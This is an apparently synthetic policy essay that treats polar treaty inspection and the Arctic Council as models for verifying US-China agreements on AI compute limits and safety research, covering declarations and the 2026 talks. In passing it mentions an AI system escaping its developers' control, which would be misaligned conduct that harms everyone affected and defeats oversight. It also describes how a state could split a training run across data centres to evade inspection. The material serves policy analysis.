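# Polar treaty inspection and science regimes as models for verifying AI agreements between rivals

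## The polar agreements and the AI limits they might inform

The Antarctic Treaty and the Arctic Council are frameworks for cooperation between governments that do not much trust each other. The treaty, signed by twelve states in 1959, keeps Antarctica free of military activity and lets its leading members inspect one another's stations there. The Council, set up in 1996 by eight Arctic states including Russia and the United States, has no such power. It is a forum where its members have studied the region's environment together.

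Some researchers want governments to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), or at least to study its dangers jointly, but the two governments whose consent matters most, those of the United States and China, are rivals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state may refuse to limit its own AI work if it cannot trust others to do the same, because acting alone could put it at a disadvantage. An AI limit would therefore need verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether each party is keeping the agreement. Rivals have been doing this on the ground in Antarctica since the 1960s.

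### The Antarctic Treaty

*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) has only fourteen articles. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it during the Cold War, and it came into force on 23 June 1961. It applies to the area south of 60 degrees south, including ice shelves, although states keep their usual rights on the high seas there.

Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes. It bans "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns against treating those examples as the whole ban, since a state could use the continent for unpeaceful ends in other ways. The same article allows military personnel and equipment if they serve research or some other peaceful purpose. So an inspector who meets soldiers at a station can't tell whether their presence is a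 violation without knowing what they are there to do.

Article V bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste, but a state may run a station or a ship on nuclear power.

The treaty leaves open who owns Antarctica. Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom each claim a part of it, and Russia and the United States maintain that they have grounds to make claims of their own. Under Article IV, no state gives up its claim or has to recognise another's. No state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken its case. A country can therefore build a station in a sector that another country claims without either of them conceding anything.

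Two articles of the Antarctic Treaty cover science. States are free to do research anywhere in Antarctica, and they agree to exchange plans, staff and results "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which leaves each state considerable discretion over how much it shares.

Article VII is the provision that most interests designers of other agreements. It lets states with a vote under the treaty appoint observers, the treaty's word for inspectors. Observers have complete freedom of access, at any time, to every part of Antarctica, including all stations, installations and equipment, and ships and aircraft at the points where they load or unload. The same states may also observe from the air. Observers are citizens of the state that appoints them, and only that state's courts have jurisdiction over them while they do their work. There is no international inspectorate, so New Zealand,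 for example, would send its own observers to inspect an American station.

Article VII also obliges every party to give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring. These self-reports are the treaty's declarations. CSIS treats inspection and notice as two tiers of a single monitoring system, and they work best together because inspectors can compare a declaration with what they find, and the chance of a visit gives the declaring state a reason to be accurate.

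Only Antarctic Treaty members with a vote, called Consultative Parties, have the right to inspect. The original twelve members have a vote regardless of their research. Any member of the United Nations may join the treaty, but a state that joins later has a vote only while it carries out "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition. In May 2026 the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan counted 58 parties, 29 of them Consultative, in *The 48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (ATCM 48) (Results)* (2026). Canada, Belarus and Türkiye had applied for Consultative status, and the meeting left their requests under discussion.

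Consultative Parties take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can veto a measure. But Article IX lets states use their rights under the treaty, including the right to inspect, whether or not the parties have agreed on measures to facilitate them. One hostile government can therefore block a new rule about how inspections should run, but it cannot veto an inspection.

### The Arctic Council

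Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States created the Arctic Council on 19 September 1996 by signing a short political declaration, rather than a treaty, in Ottawa (Government of Canada, *Declaration on the Establishment of the Arctic Council*, 1996). The declaration describes the Council as a "high level forum" for common Arctic issues, especially sustainable development and environmental protection. Under a footnote, the Council "should not deal with matters related to military security" (Centre for International Law, *1996 Declaration on the Establishment of the Arctic Council*, 1996).

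All eight member states of the Arctic Council must agree to any decision. Six organisations of Arctic Indigenous peoples also take part, with full rights of consultation but no vote. The Council's "observers" are non-Arctic states and outside organisations that contribute to its projects, whereas observers under the Antarctic Treaty carry out inspections.

Most of the Arctic Council's work happens in six working groups, which are standing scientific or technical bodies that gather data and write assessments, and in a separate expert group on black carbon and methane. One working group, the Arctic Monitoring and Assessment Programme, tracks pollution and climate change. The Council says that it has no programming budget, so one or more member states must sponsor each project, and that it cannot implement or enforce its own recommendations. The eight member states have negotiated three binding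 agreements through the Council, on search and rescue (2011), oil spills (2013) and scientific cooperation (2017), but these did not give it authority over its members.

The Ottawa Declaration does not provide for inspection. This is less of a gap than it may seem, because the declaration contains no promise among the eight states to refrain from anything an inspector could look for.

The main difference between the two regimes is that Antarctic inspection checks compliance, while the Arctic Council produces shared knowledge. In Antarctica, an observer visits a station, compares it with the rules and reports to the other Consultative Parties. The Council produces work such as an assessment of how pollution is spreading, which all eight governments can use. A state that deceives Antarctic inspectors may be hiding a military threat, whereas a state that withholds Arctic data leaves a gap in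 the scientific record. The Antarctic Treaty also provides for exchanges of scientific staff and results, but the Council has no compliance role and so offers no methods for detecting cheating.

The Council's informality did not protect it from politics either. *Arctic Repercussions of Russia's Invasion* (2022), from the German research institute SWP, recounts that the other seven states paused their participation after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Much of the work was still suspended as the Council's thirtieth anniversary approached, according to *Семь бед, один совет* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

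### How a frontier AI model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. The model is a neural network, a very large set of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a strength, which is a number called a weight. At first the network is useless, so developers train it on text, images or other data. Whenever it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that it does better. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned.

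This process is called a training run. Its first and most compute-intensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in a shorter stage, post-training, and deploy it to respond to users. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The chips sit in data centres, which are buildings or groups of buildings that house computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that the cooling equipment is the main feature that identifies a data centre from above. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and used public sources to identify the facilities that house 15% of them. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government that searched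 harder would find more. The small share that Epoch located is one reason Koopmanschap and Barten expect an agreement to rely at first on declarations, supplemented by a search for hidden chips.

The workload of a set of chips is what they are computing at a given time. The same chips can run different workloads, so a data centre that trained a model last month may be answering users' queries today.

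Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. People in the field also use the word for the hardware, or for its speed, which causes some confusion. Here it means the total number of single arithmetic operations, and the unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The total depends on how many chips are working, how fast they are and for how long:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

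Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second (about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip) and training uses half of that capacity. Ten thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days, and one thousand would take 23 days. A run on a hundred thousand chips for a hundred days, which is within the range that Bengio and colleagues describe, would total about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer with fewer chips can reach the same total by training for longer, so the number of chips in a building does not by itself show whether anyone there has crossed a limit.

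Compute appeals to people who want to regulate AI because large amounts of it require expensive chips that inspectors can count and that must be housed in a building. A limit on training also takes effect before there are finished weights, which anyone who obtains them can copy. But compute is a rough measure of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and a limit that counted only pre-training would miss both.

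### Two kinds of AI agreement

An agreement of the first kind would limit development. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The draft proposes a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, in which nobody could carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

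The draft's figures are consistent with each other. On the assumptions above, 16 chips would need about four years to reach the upper threshold, though they would pass the lower one in about two weeks. The upper threshold is also strict. By the draft's own estimate, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the coalition would forbid new runs at a scale that developers have already passed. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist yet.

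A limit of this kind depends almost entirely on verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as whatever gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. This standard is modest and sensible. It doesn't require certainty, so the parties still have to decide how much confidence is enough.

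The second kind is joint safety research, in which rival states would together study how AI systems fail, or how to test and control them, without either side promising to build less. The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing so far to an Arctic Council assessment. Over 100 experts guided it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It summarises existing evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations. China appears on its printed list of nominating countries but the United States does not, so it is not clear that even this fairly undemanding exercise has involved both main rivals. A joint programme of experiments would be more demanding, since each side would have to decide what to show the other.

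A state could want either kind of agreement without the other. The two also need different mechanisms, so the Antarctic Treaty is mainly a model for the first kind and the Arctic Council for the second.

### An invented case: States A and B

The following case is invented, and it is much simpler than any real negotiation would be.

States A and B are rivals with large AI industries. They agree not to carry out any training run that uses more than a fixed amount of compute, and each declares 40 data centres to the other. Both may still train any model below the limit and run finished models for any number of users. The declared data centres will therefore be busy day and night, and most of their work will be allowed under the agreement.

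A needs to know whether B's 40 data centres are doing what B says they are doing, and whether B has a forty-first, or a large number of chips scattered in places that nobody would call a data centre. These questions correspond to Baker and colleagues' distinction between declared and undeclared uses of compute. Good evidence on one question does not answer the other, because A could place inspectors in all 40 buildings and still miss a prohibited run elsewhere.

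A also cannot verify compliance by inspecting each data centre separately. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training, which splits a single run between separate sites, will let many data centres act as one. If B spread a run of twice the permitted size evenly over its 40 data centres, each would contribute only a twentieth of the limit, and an inspector who looked at any one alone would see nothing wrong.

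The case leaves out a lot. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers many states, restricts some research as well as training, and tracks new chips from the factory. Many real data centres belong to companies, which have their own secrets to protect from competitors and governments. The equal lists are also a simplification, since real rivals are unlikely to start with the same number of sites. The one with fewer chips might see a shared limit as favourable or as a trap.

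## Getting rivals to accept inspection

In 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect any station in Antarctica at any time. Less than four years later they failed to agree on how many times a year inspectors could visit their home territories to look for nuclear tests. An agreement to limit AI would need inspectors in data centres on the rivals' home soil, so its designers have to know how much the Antarctic success depended on the location.

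### Why governments wanted an Antarctic treaty

American officials feared that the Soviet Union might soon put nuclear weapons in Antarctica, and *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (Musto, 2019) lists this fear among the reasons the United States led the negotiations. Newspapers made more lurid claims, such as a New York Times warning from October 1959, quoted in Beck's *Fifty years on*, that Soviet launching pads could "blackmail the entire Southern Hemisphere". Beck points out that a military expert might have dismissed this, because the missiles and submarines of the time had limited range and were very hard to operate in Antarctica. But officials read such articles, and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, heard similar worries when he visited Australia and New Zealand in 1958. The Soviet Union had its own fears about what "western imperialists" might do in Antarctica.

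On Beck's reading, each bloc wanted to stop the other from militarising Antarctica but had little desire to do so itself, which gave the continent what he calls a "negative strategic utility". A state in that position gives up little by accepting a ban and has good reason to want inspectors, who can tell it whether its rival is complying.

Other governments worried more about territory. Argentina, Britain and Chile all claimed the Antarctic Peninsula, and in 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. Three of the four active Soviet bases stood on land Australia claimed, and Australia had no agreed way to find out what went on inside them. John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, thought that "fear of chaos" over claims was a principal cause of the treaty. In a passage Beck quotes, Heap wrote that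 the parties "gained little from it" but that it was worthwhile because of what they stood to lose without it.

The United States had a possible claim of its own to give up. From 1924 it refused to recognise anyone's sovereignty in Antarctica, yet it spent about two decades quietly building a case for its own, as Muntean (2025) recounts in *One century of US policy toward Antarctica*. In 1936 Congress approved a gold medal for the explorer Lincoln Ellsworth for claiming some 350,000 square miles for the country. President Eisenhower decided in 1958 that an Antarctica without explicit sovereignty, open to all scientists and closed to military use, would suit the country better. He had time to consider the question, as *The Return of Antarctica and the Origins and Future of Potential Conflict* (2014) describes six years of high-level meetings on it and suggests that the apparent lack of urgency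 may have helped officials speak frankly.

### How inspection got into the treaty

The International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme in 1957 and 1958, had already brought scientists from both blocs to Antarctica. In May 1958 Eisenhower invited the other eleven governments with programmes there to negotiate. The American military's Joint Chiefs of Staff had misgivings about including the Soviet Union, but Muntean writes that Eisenhower did so because he saw no other way to get agreement on managing the continent. Paul Berkman, in an essay published alongside Beck's, counts sixty secret meetings over the next eighteen months.

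Unrestricted inspection is hard to reconcile with a territorial claim. If an American observer asked Chile for permission to enter a station in the Chilean sector, the United States would be treating the land as Chilean. But if Chile let the observer in without requiring permission, it might seem to concede that the land was not its own. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty removed this difficulty by freezing territorial claims.

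An AI agreement may need a similar clause. The United States and China already quarrel over American chip export controls and accusations of AI theft, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists both among the sources of mistrust. China might be more willing to declare its chips if the agreement specified that declaring them would not count as an admission about how it got them.

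By October 1959 the United States had settled its conditions for signing the treaty, which the US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* set out. They included the freeze on claims, "an effective right of inspection by the U.S. of all activities in Antarctica", and signature by the Soviet Union and all seven claimant states. Compulsory jurisdiction for the International Court of Justice was on a second list, of things the Americans wanted but might give up.

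The words "by the U.S." partly reflected American experience in Korea. The 1953 armistice had assigned inspection there to a commission of Swedish, Swiss, Polish and Czechoslovak officers, with each side choosing two of the countries. No member could break a tie, so the Polish and Czechoslovak members could obstruct investigations in the North, and in 1956 the American-led command expelled the inspection teams from the South. In Antarctica, the Americans wanted observers who answered to their own government and could start an inspection without anyone else's agreement.

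The Soviet Union put up little resistance. In May 1959 its ambassador in Washington said he foresaw no major difficulty over observers, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959). By then, both sides were ready to drop any limit on the number of observers.

At the conference, Australia and Argentina proposed allowing non-military nuclear explosions and nuclear waste disposal after notice and consultation. The Soviet delegation wanted a flat ban, partly because exceptions would complicate inspection, as the chief American delegate, Herman Phleger, reported in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*. The treaty adopted the flat ban. But it also allows soldiers and military equipment for peaceful work, an exception the United States insisted on against prolonged Soviet resistance,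 according to a New Zealand newspaper editorial, *Antarctic Treaty* (1960). The nuclear rule therefore leaves an inspector much less to interpret than the military one. AI negotiators will face the same choice whenever somebody asks for an exception to a training limit, say for medical research.

The timing was lucky. The Soviet delegate, Vasili Kuznetsov, spoke of "favourable conditions", and Beck lists progress in the nuclear test talks and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's visit to the United States in September 1959. Five months after the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations collapsed.

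The treaty then had to get through the United States Senate in that worse climate. According to a wire report printed in New Zealand under the headline *Antarctic Treaty*, witnesses at a June 1960 hearing called the treaty a "giveaway" to the Soviet Union, and several members of Congress wanted the United States to claim territory instead. Other critics feared that the exception for military personnel would make evasion easier. The Senate approved the treaty that August by 66 votes to 21. If the negotiations had run six months longer, the countries might not have agreed on a treaty.

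### What later treaties copied

Phleger told Congress that the treaty would "prove a valuable source of practical experience" in inspection and was a precedent for disarmament. He also thought the United States would lose credibility if it rejected the treaty while demanding verified arms control elsewhere. Musto quotes the Eisenhower administration's initial view that Antarctic provisions would "not influence [broader] disarmament negotiations, either favorably or unfavorably". The administration saw this as an advantage because it did not want to restrict its options in places that mattered more.

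The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was the first big test of Phleger's hope. It repeated the Antarctic bans on bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests in nearly identical language. The United States also wanted to copy the unrestricted inspections, but the Soviet Union objected that safety required reciprocal visits with approval in advance, and it largely prevailed. States may visit one another's stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies on a basis of reciprocity and after reasonable notice. They have no right to inspect satellites in orbit, where the military hardware is.

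In negotiations over the Seabed Treaty of 1971, the Soviet Union wanted to ban all military uses of the ocean floor, as in Antarctica. The United States insisted on banning only nuclear weapons. Musto writes that it prevailed by arguing that this would be easier to enforce and would still deal with the greatest threat. The narrower ban also let the US Navy keep the listening equipment it used to track Soviet submarines.

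Latin American governments, which agreed a nuclear-free zone of their own in 1967, were not much impressed by the Antarctic example either. Their diplomats dismissed it as covering an area "of eternal snow", while their own region was populated. *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (Musto, 2019) concludes that later agreements took broad inspiration from Antarctica but that regional differences limited what they could adapt. So Phleger was about half right. Negotiators readily reused the prohibitions, but for space and the seabed they left out the right to inspect any site without asking first, which an AI agreement would need most.

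### Inspection on home soil

The nuclear test-ban talks are a closer comparison for data centres. In 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a complete ban on tests. Each could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside the others' borders, but instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders regarded such visits as a cover for spying.

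The dispute narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three. American negotiators, who had once asked for about twenty, came down to eight or ten and then, early in 1963, to seven. Neither side moved further, and the attempt at a complete ban failed with the two sides about four inspections a year apart. The number was probably not the only obstacle, since they had not agreed on how an inspection would work either. Both governments had been willing to drop any limit on observers in Antarctica.

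The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests and had no on-site inspections. In the Senate debate, Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, looked for reassurance in Soviet motives. He argued that Soviet scientists probably believed they had reached rough technical parity, and that the Cuban missile crisis had given Soviet leaders a sobering glimpse of nuclear war.

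In 1963, negotiators could not agree on inspection, so they limited the test ban to what each side could check from outside. The AI equivalent might be a limit on the number of very large data centres, which satellites can help to find, with no limit on what their chips compute. That would be better than nothing, but a state could comply and still train any model it liked in the data centres it was allowed.

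Rivals will sometimes accept inspectors on their home soil. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union could each carry out up to twenty short-notice inspections a year at first, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. This is the most encouraging precedent for inspecting data centres, because the plants were secret, valuable and in the middle of the host's own territory. But the agreement came 28 years after the Antarctic Treaty, when the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a deal, so the Antarctic precedent probably contributed little to it.

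Rivals can also agree to a restriction without providing for inspection. The Svalbard Treaty of 1920 recognised Norway's sovereignty over an Arctic archipelago, and in return Norway promised not to allow naval bases, fortifications or any use of the islands for "warlike purposes". The treaty has no inspection article. Since the 1990s, a large ground station near Longyearbyen, the main settlement, has downloaded data from satellites. Svalbard is an excellent place to do this because it is so far north that a satellite in polar orbit passes within range on every circuit. Images that help weather forecasters may also help an army. Russia has accused Norway of allowing military use of the islands, which Norway denies.

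Russia has no right under the treaty to send observers to the ground station, and Norway's own supervision is unlikely to satisfy a government that distrusts Norway. Inspection might not end the argument, since inspectors couldn't tell by looking at an antenna who receives its pictures, but it would at least give the two governments some common facts. An AI agreement that relied on each state to supervise its own developers would probably produce the same kind of quarrel, and sooner, because far more money would be at stake.

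### Was Antarctica too easy?

A sceptic can argue that low stakes made the Antarctic inspections possible, and that the inspections contributed little to the peace that followed. In 1959 neither superpower had weapons in Antarctica or firm plans to put any there. Musto describes the treaty as having "froze[n] a demilitarized continent in place". Inspectors could find only things that neither side had much reason to build, so both governments gave up almost nothing by accepting them. When the same governments did have something to hide, in their nuclear test programmes, they negotiated for years over a handful of visits and failed to agree. On this view, Antarctica is an unusually easy case and offers only weak support for inspecting data centres.

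This objection is mostly right, but the Moon is a partial counterexample. Neither superpower had a lunar station to hide in 1967, yet the Soviet Union still refused unrestricted visits, so low stakes were apparently not enough. Antarctica also had disputed territorial claims, which gave a dozen governments a reason to settle quickly, and scientific cooperation was already under way there.

Defenders of the Antarctic example can reply that the best time to create a right to inspect is when governments have little to lose by agreeing to it, provided that the right lasts. The Antarctic Treaty has no end date, although contemporaries expected it to expire. Time reported in December 1959 that it guaranteed the peace of the continent for 34 years, and Paul Daniels, a leading figure in the negotiations, later wrote that it would run for thirty. After thirty years any Consultative Party could ask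 for a conference to review the treaty, but Beck notes that the parties used the anniversary in 1991 to celebrate it. The right to inspect survived the crises over Berlin and Cuba. It also covers stations and equipment that nobody had thought of in 1959, including satellite receivers. If governments had waited until they owned such things, each would have bargained to protect its own.

This is a convincing account of Antarctica. But the stakes there have stayed fairly low, so 65 years of inspections cannot show that an inspection right granted when governments had little to lose would survive once what was being inspected became very valuable. A government that regretted granting the Antarctic right would also have to consider what would happen to the territorial claims frozen by the treaty if it fell apart. An AI agreement would not give governments a similar reason to stay in unless its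 designers tied it to something else that both sides wanted to keep, perhaps access to chips.

### Applying this to data centres

Data centres are a harder case for inspection than Antarctic stations in nearly every respect. They stand on national territory, and their computations are very valuable to companies and armed forces. The difference is especially large when it comes to secrets. In 1961 American officials drew up rules for keeping classified papers from foreign observers in Antarctica. The US State Department called these rules one of the first instances of "inspection law". Staff were to let an observer read a secret document only as far as needed to establish that it was a document. Stations and ships were to keep such papers to a minimum.

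Those rules were based on the assumption that secrets were incidental to a station, so its staff could leave most of them at home. In an AI data centre, the secrets are the model's weights and the code that trains it, and the operator cannot remove them before a visit and still show what the chips are doing. Part of the 1961 approach could still apply. An observer could identify the type of document without reading it, and an AI inspector might likewise need to establish only that a workload is answering users and is not a large training run, without seeing the weights or the users' questions. Whether this can be done reliably is a hard technical question.

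With AI, too, the time when consent to inspection was easy to get has passed for existing data centres, whose owners have spent fortunes on them. It may not have passed for facilities that nobody has built yet, and both sides would concede less today if inspection applied only to future sites above some size. That would leave many chips uninspected, which could be enough for a violation. Still, if the value of these sites keeps rising, consent will be harder to get later.

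Whether rivals accept inspection depends largely on whether they see the most powerful AI as a prize or a hazard. In Antarctica, each superpower cared more about denying the continent to the other than about using it. A government that expects advanced AI to bring lasting military superiority will not see AI that way, and will have good reason to break a limit and keep inspectors out. A government that believed nobody could control systems above the limit would see little gain in cheating and would badly want to know that its rival wasn't cheating. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement with the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling, believe such systems could not be controlled, but neither Washington nor Beijing has acted as if it agrees.

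### The 2026 argument over an agreement with China

The week before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued in *AI Dialogue with China* that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing. It based this on two precedents. The first is the 1922 agreement by five naval powers to limit their battleships. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, after the others had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The second is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history while other states complied.

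R Street concludes that a formal limit harms whoever honours it when cheating is easy and hard to detect, and that this applies to AI. It argues that AI has no measurable equivalent of a battleship's tonnage, and that a research programme that complied with a treaty would be indistinguishable from one that did not.

The precedents are less damaging than they look. Japan left openly and the limits stayed in force until the end of 1936, so the other navies had two years' warning, which is more than an AI agreement might give. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, so it is a strong warning against signing an unverified agreement but does not show that a verified one would fail. R Street's doubts about measurement concern the number of parameters (weights) in a model, which is a poor guide to what the model can do, but most designers of AI limits would count compute and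 chips instead. The most important claim is that inspectors could not tell compliance from cheating. If it is true, R Street is right and the rest of the argument does not matter.

On the other side, former American officials argued in July that safety talks with China serve American security because they offer insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). R Street would accept much of this case for talks, but the case for a binding safety pact has to go further. It holds that some AI systems, such as one that escapes its developers' control or helps terrorists make a weapon, would hurt both countries whichever of them built them, and that neither country will slow down alone for fear of falling behind. Talks cannot remove that fear, because promises made in them are no easier to check than promises made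 in a treaty.

That seems to explain why a pact would be useful. It does not show that one is achievable, and an unverified pact would have most of the faults that R Street describes. Both sides of the debate should therefore want better verification, supporters to make a pact possible and skeptics to find out whether their pessimism is justified.

### Where the official talks stand

The two governments have so far done roughly what R Street advised. At the Beijing summit in May they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. The first dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times's *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, leads the American side of those negotiations. R Street had criticised this choice in advance, arguing that a finance ministry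 should not set technical norms for AI safety.

During Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November (*Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

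Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the dialogue would share methods for testing AI and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared testing methods would be a modest start on joint safety research. Neither measure limits what anyone may build or gives anyone a right to inspect.

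The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November showed how far apart Trump and Xi are on AI regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Beijing might now see a shared ceiling on compute as a way to make an American lead permanent.

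They did agree on one point of substance. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi accepted that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He said competition between the two countries would not affect this (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The promise would be hard to inspect even if both sides wanted inspection, because the evidence lies in command procedures and software that no army shows its rivals.

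As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of the dialogue's November round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of their time.

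## Setting the limit and declaring what it covers

Once two rivals have agreed to let inspectors in, they have to write down what the inspectors will check. First they choose a limit whose violation an outsider could detect, and then each side declares everything it has that falls under the limit. The Antarctic Treaty provides for both steps. Its prohibitions and declaration requirements are useful models for drafters, but many governments do not file the declarations.

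### Purposes and prohibited acts

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty combines a broad test, "peaceful purposes only", with a list of banned military activities, and Article V adds nuclear bans.

An inspector can't see a purpose, but most of the listed items leave evidence. Fortifications stay in place, while manoeuvres and weapons tests end quickly, so an inspector has to arrive at the right moment or look for traces. Instruments can often detect a nuclear explosion from far away. Military bases are harder to identify because soldiers may support research, so an inspector has to judge purpose to tell a base from a research station.

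In 2020, American inspectors visited a South Korean station, an Italian one and a Chinese one under construction. According to CSIS, they found no weapons, military equipment or explosives at any of them, which they could establish by looking. They also found military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations, and had to judge whether their work was peaceful. The inspectors reported no violations.

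The broad test is still worth having, because a list alone would have permitted any military use that the drafters did not foresee in 1959.

The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues has a similar combination. Its first article bans the development of artificial superintelligence "by any means", and it defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that. The draft therefore adds numerical limits, and if anyone exceeds them without authorisation, the parties will presume that the aim was superintelligence. Inspectors then have to prove only that someone broke a limit.

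The draft also lets its technical body make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including training runs above the main limit. These exceptions are humane and probably necessary to get the agreement signed. But they make compliance depend on purpose again, so somebody has to decide whether a very large "medical" model is really medical.

### Advance notice in Antarctica

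Paragraph 5 of Article VII, which the British *Antarctic Treaty Act 1967* (1967) reprints in full, sets out what all parties, including those without a vote, must declare. A state must give the others an initial account when the treaty enters into force for it, and advance notice after that.

The notice covers expeditions, stations, and military personnel and equipment. A state reports every expedition by its own ships or nationals and every expedition organised in or departing from its territory. If Norwegian scientists sail from a Chilean port, both Norway and Chile must report the voyage, and any other government can compare the two reports.

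The paragraph does not mention civilian equipment with military uses, so a research institute's satellite receiver need not appear in a notice, even if its data would help an army.

For decades governments sent these notices as diplomatic notes, which was inefficient. In 2012 they agreed to use a website instead, the Electronic Information Exchange System (EIES), which the treaty's secretariat maintains. They also agreed to report more than the treaty requires, for example on research rockets.

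The website did not solve the problem. CSIS reports that by the 2023 meeting only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties had filed an annual report for each of the previous ten years. The number of parties filing had fallen by 20% over that period, and their reports usually left out some topics, including ones the treaty requires.

China filed no reports for 2017 to 2022, although it later submitted reports for two seasons. It began building its fifth Antarctic station in 2017, so the gap covers most of the construction. But the missing reports did not keep the station secret, because American inspectors visited the site in 2020 and China completed an environmental evaluation of the station in 2021.

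It is more troubling that hardly any party reports its future research plans or its military personnel and equipment. The treaty requires notice of the military items, and inspectors met military personnel at two of the three stations they visited in 2020, so some parties probably left those items blank when they had something to report.

When so many governments fail to file, the others can infer very little from a missing report. The state might be hiding something, or an official might not have got round to filing. A state also loses nothing by not filing, since its expedition can go ahead anyway.

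The parties returned to the problem in Hiroshima in May 2026, where they discussed how to improve the EIES and adopted a resolution recommending that Consultative governments "redouble efforts" to use it, according to the host's communiqué, *48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). The communiqué mentions no deadline or penalty. After a push by Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea, the treaty system released the minutes less than a month after the meeting, which *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) suggests might be a record. This made the system more open but did not supply the missing declarations.

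CSIS suggests, more practically, that a neutral body such as the secretariat report every year on who has complied. This would cost little, and an AI agreement could include it from the start.

### Limits on compute

R Street criticized AI limits, arguing that AI has nothing like a battleship's tonnage to measure. Compute is the best candidate for such a measure. Scher and colleagues note that numerical caps are common in arms control because they avoid arguments about wording. For example, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

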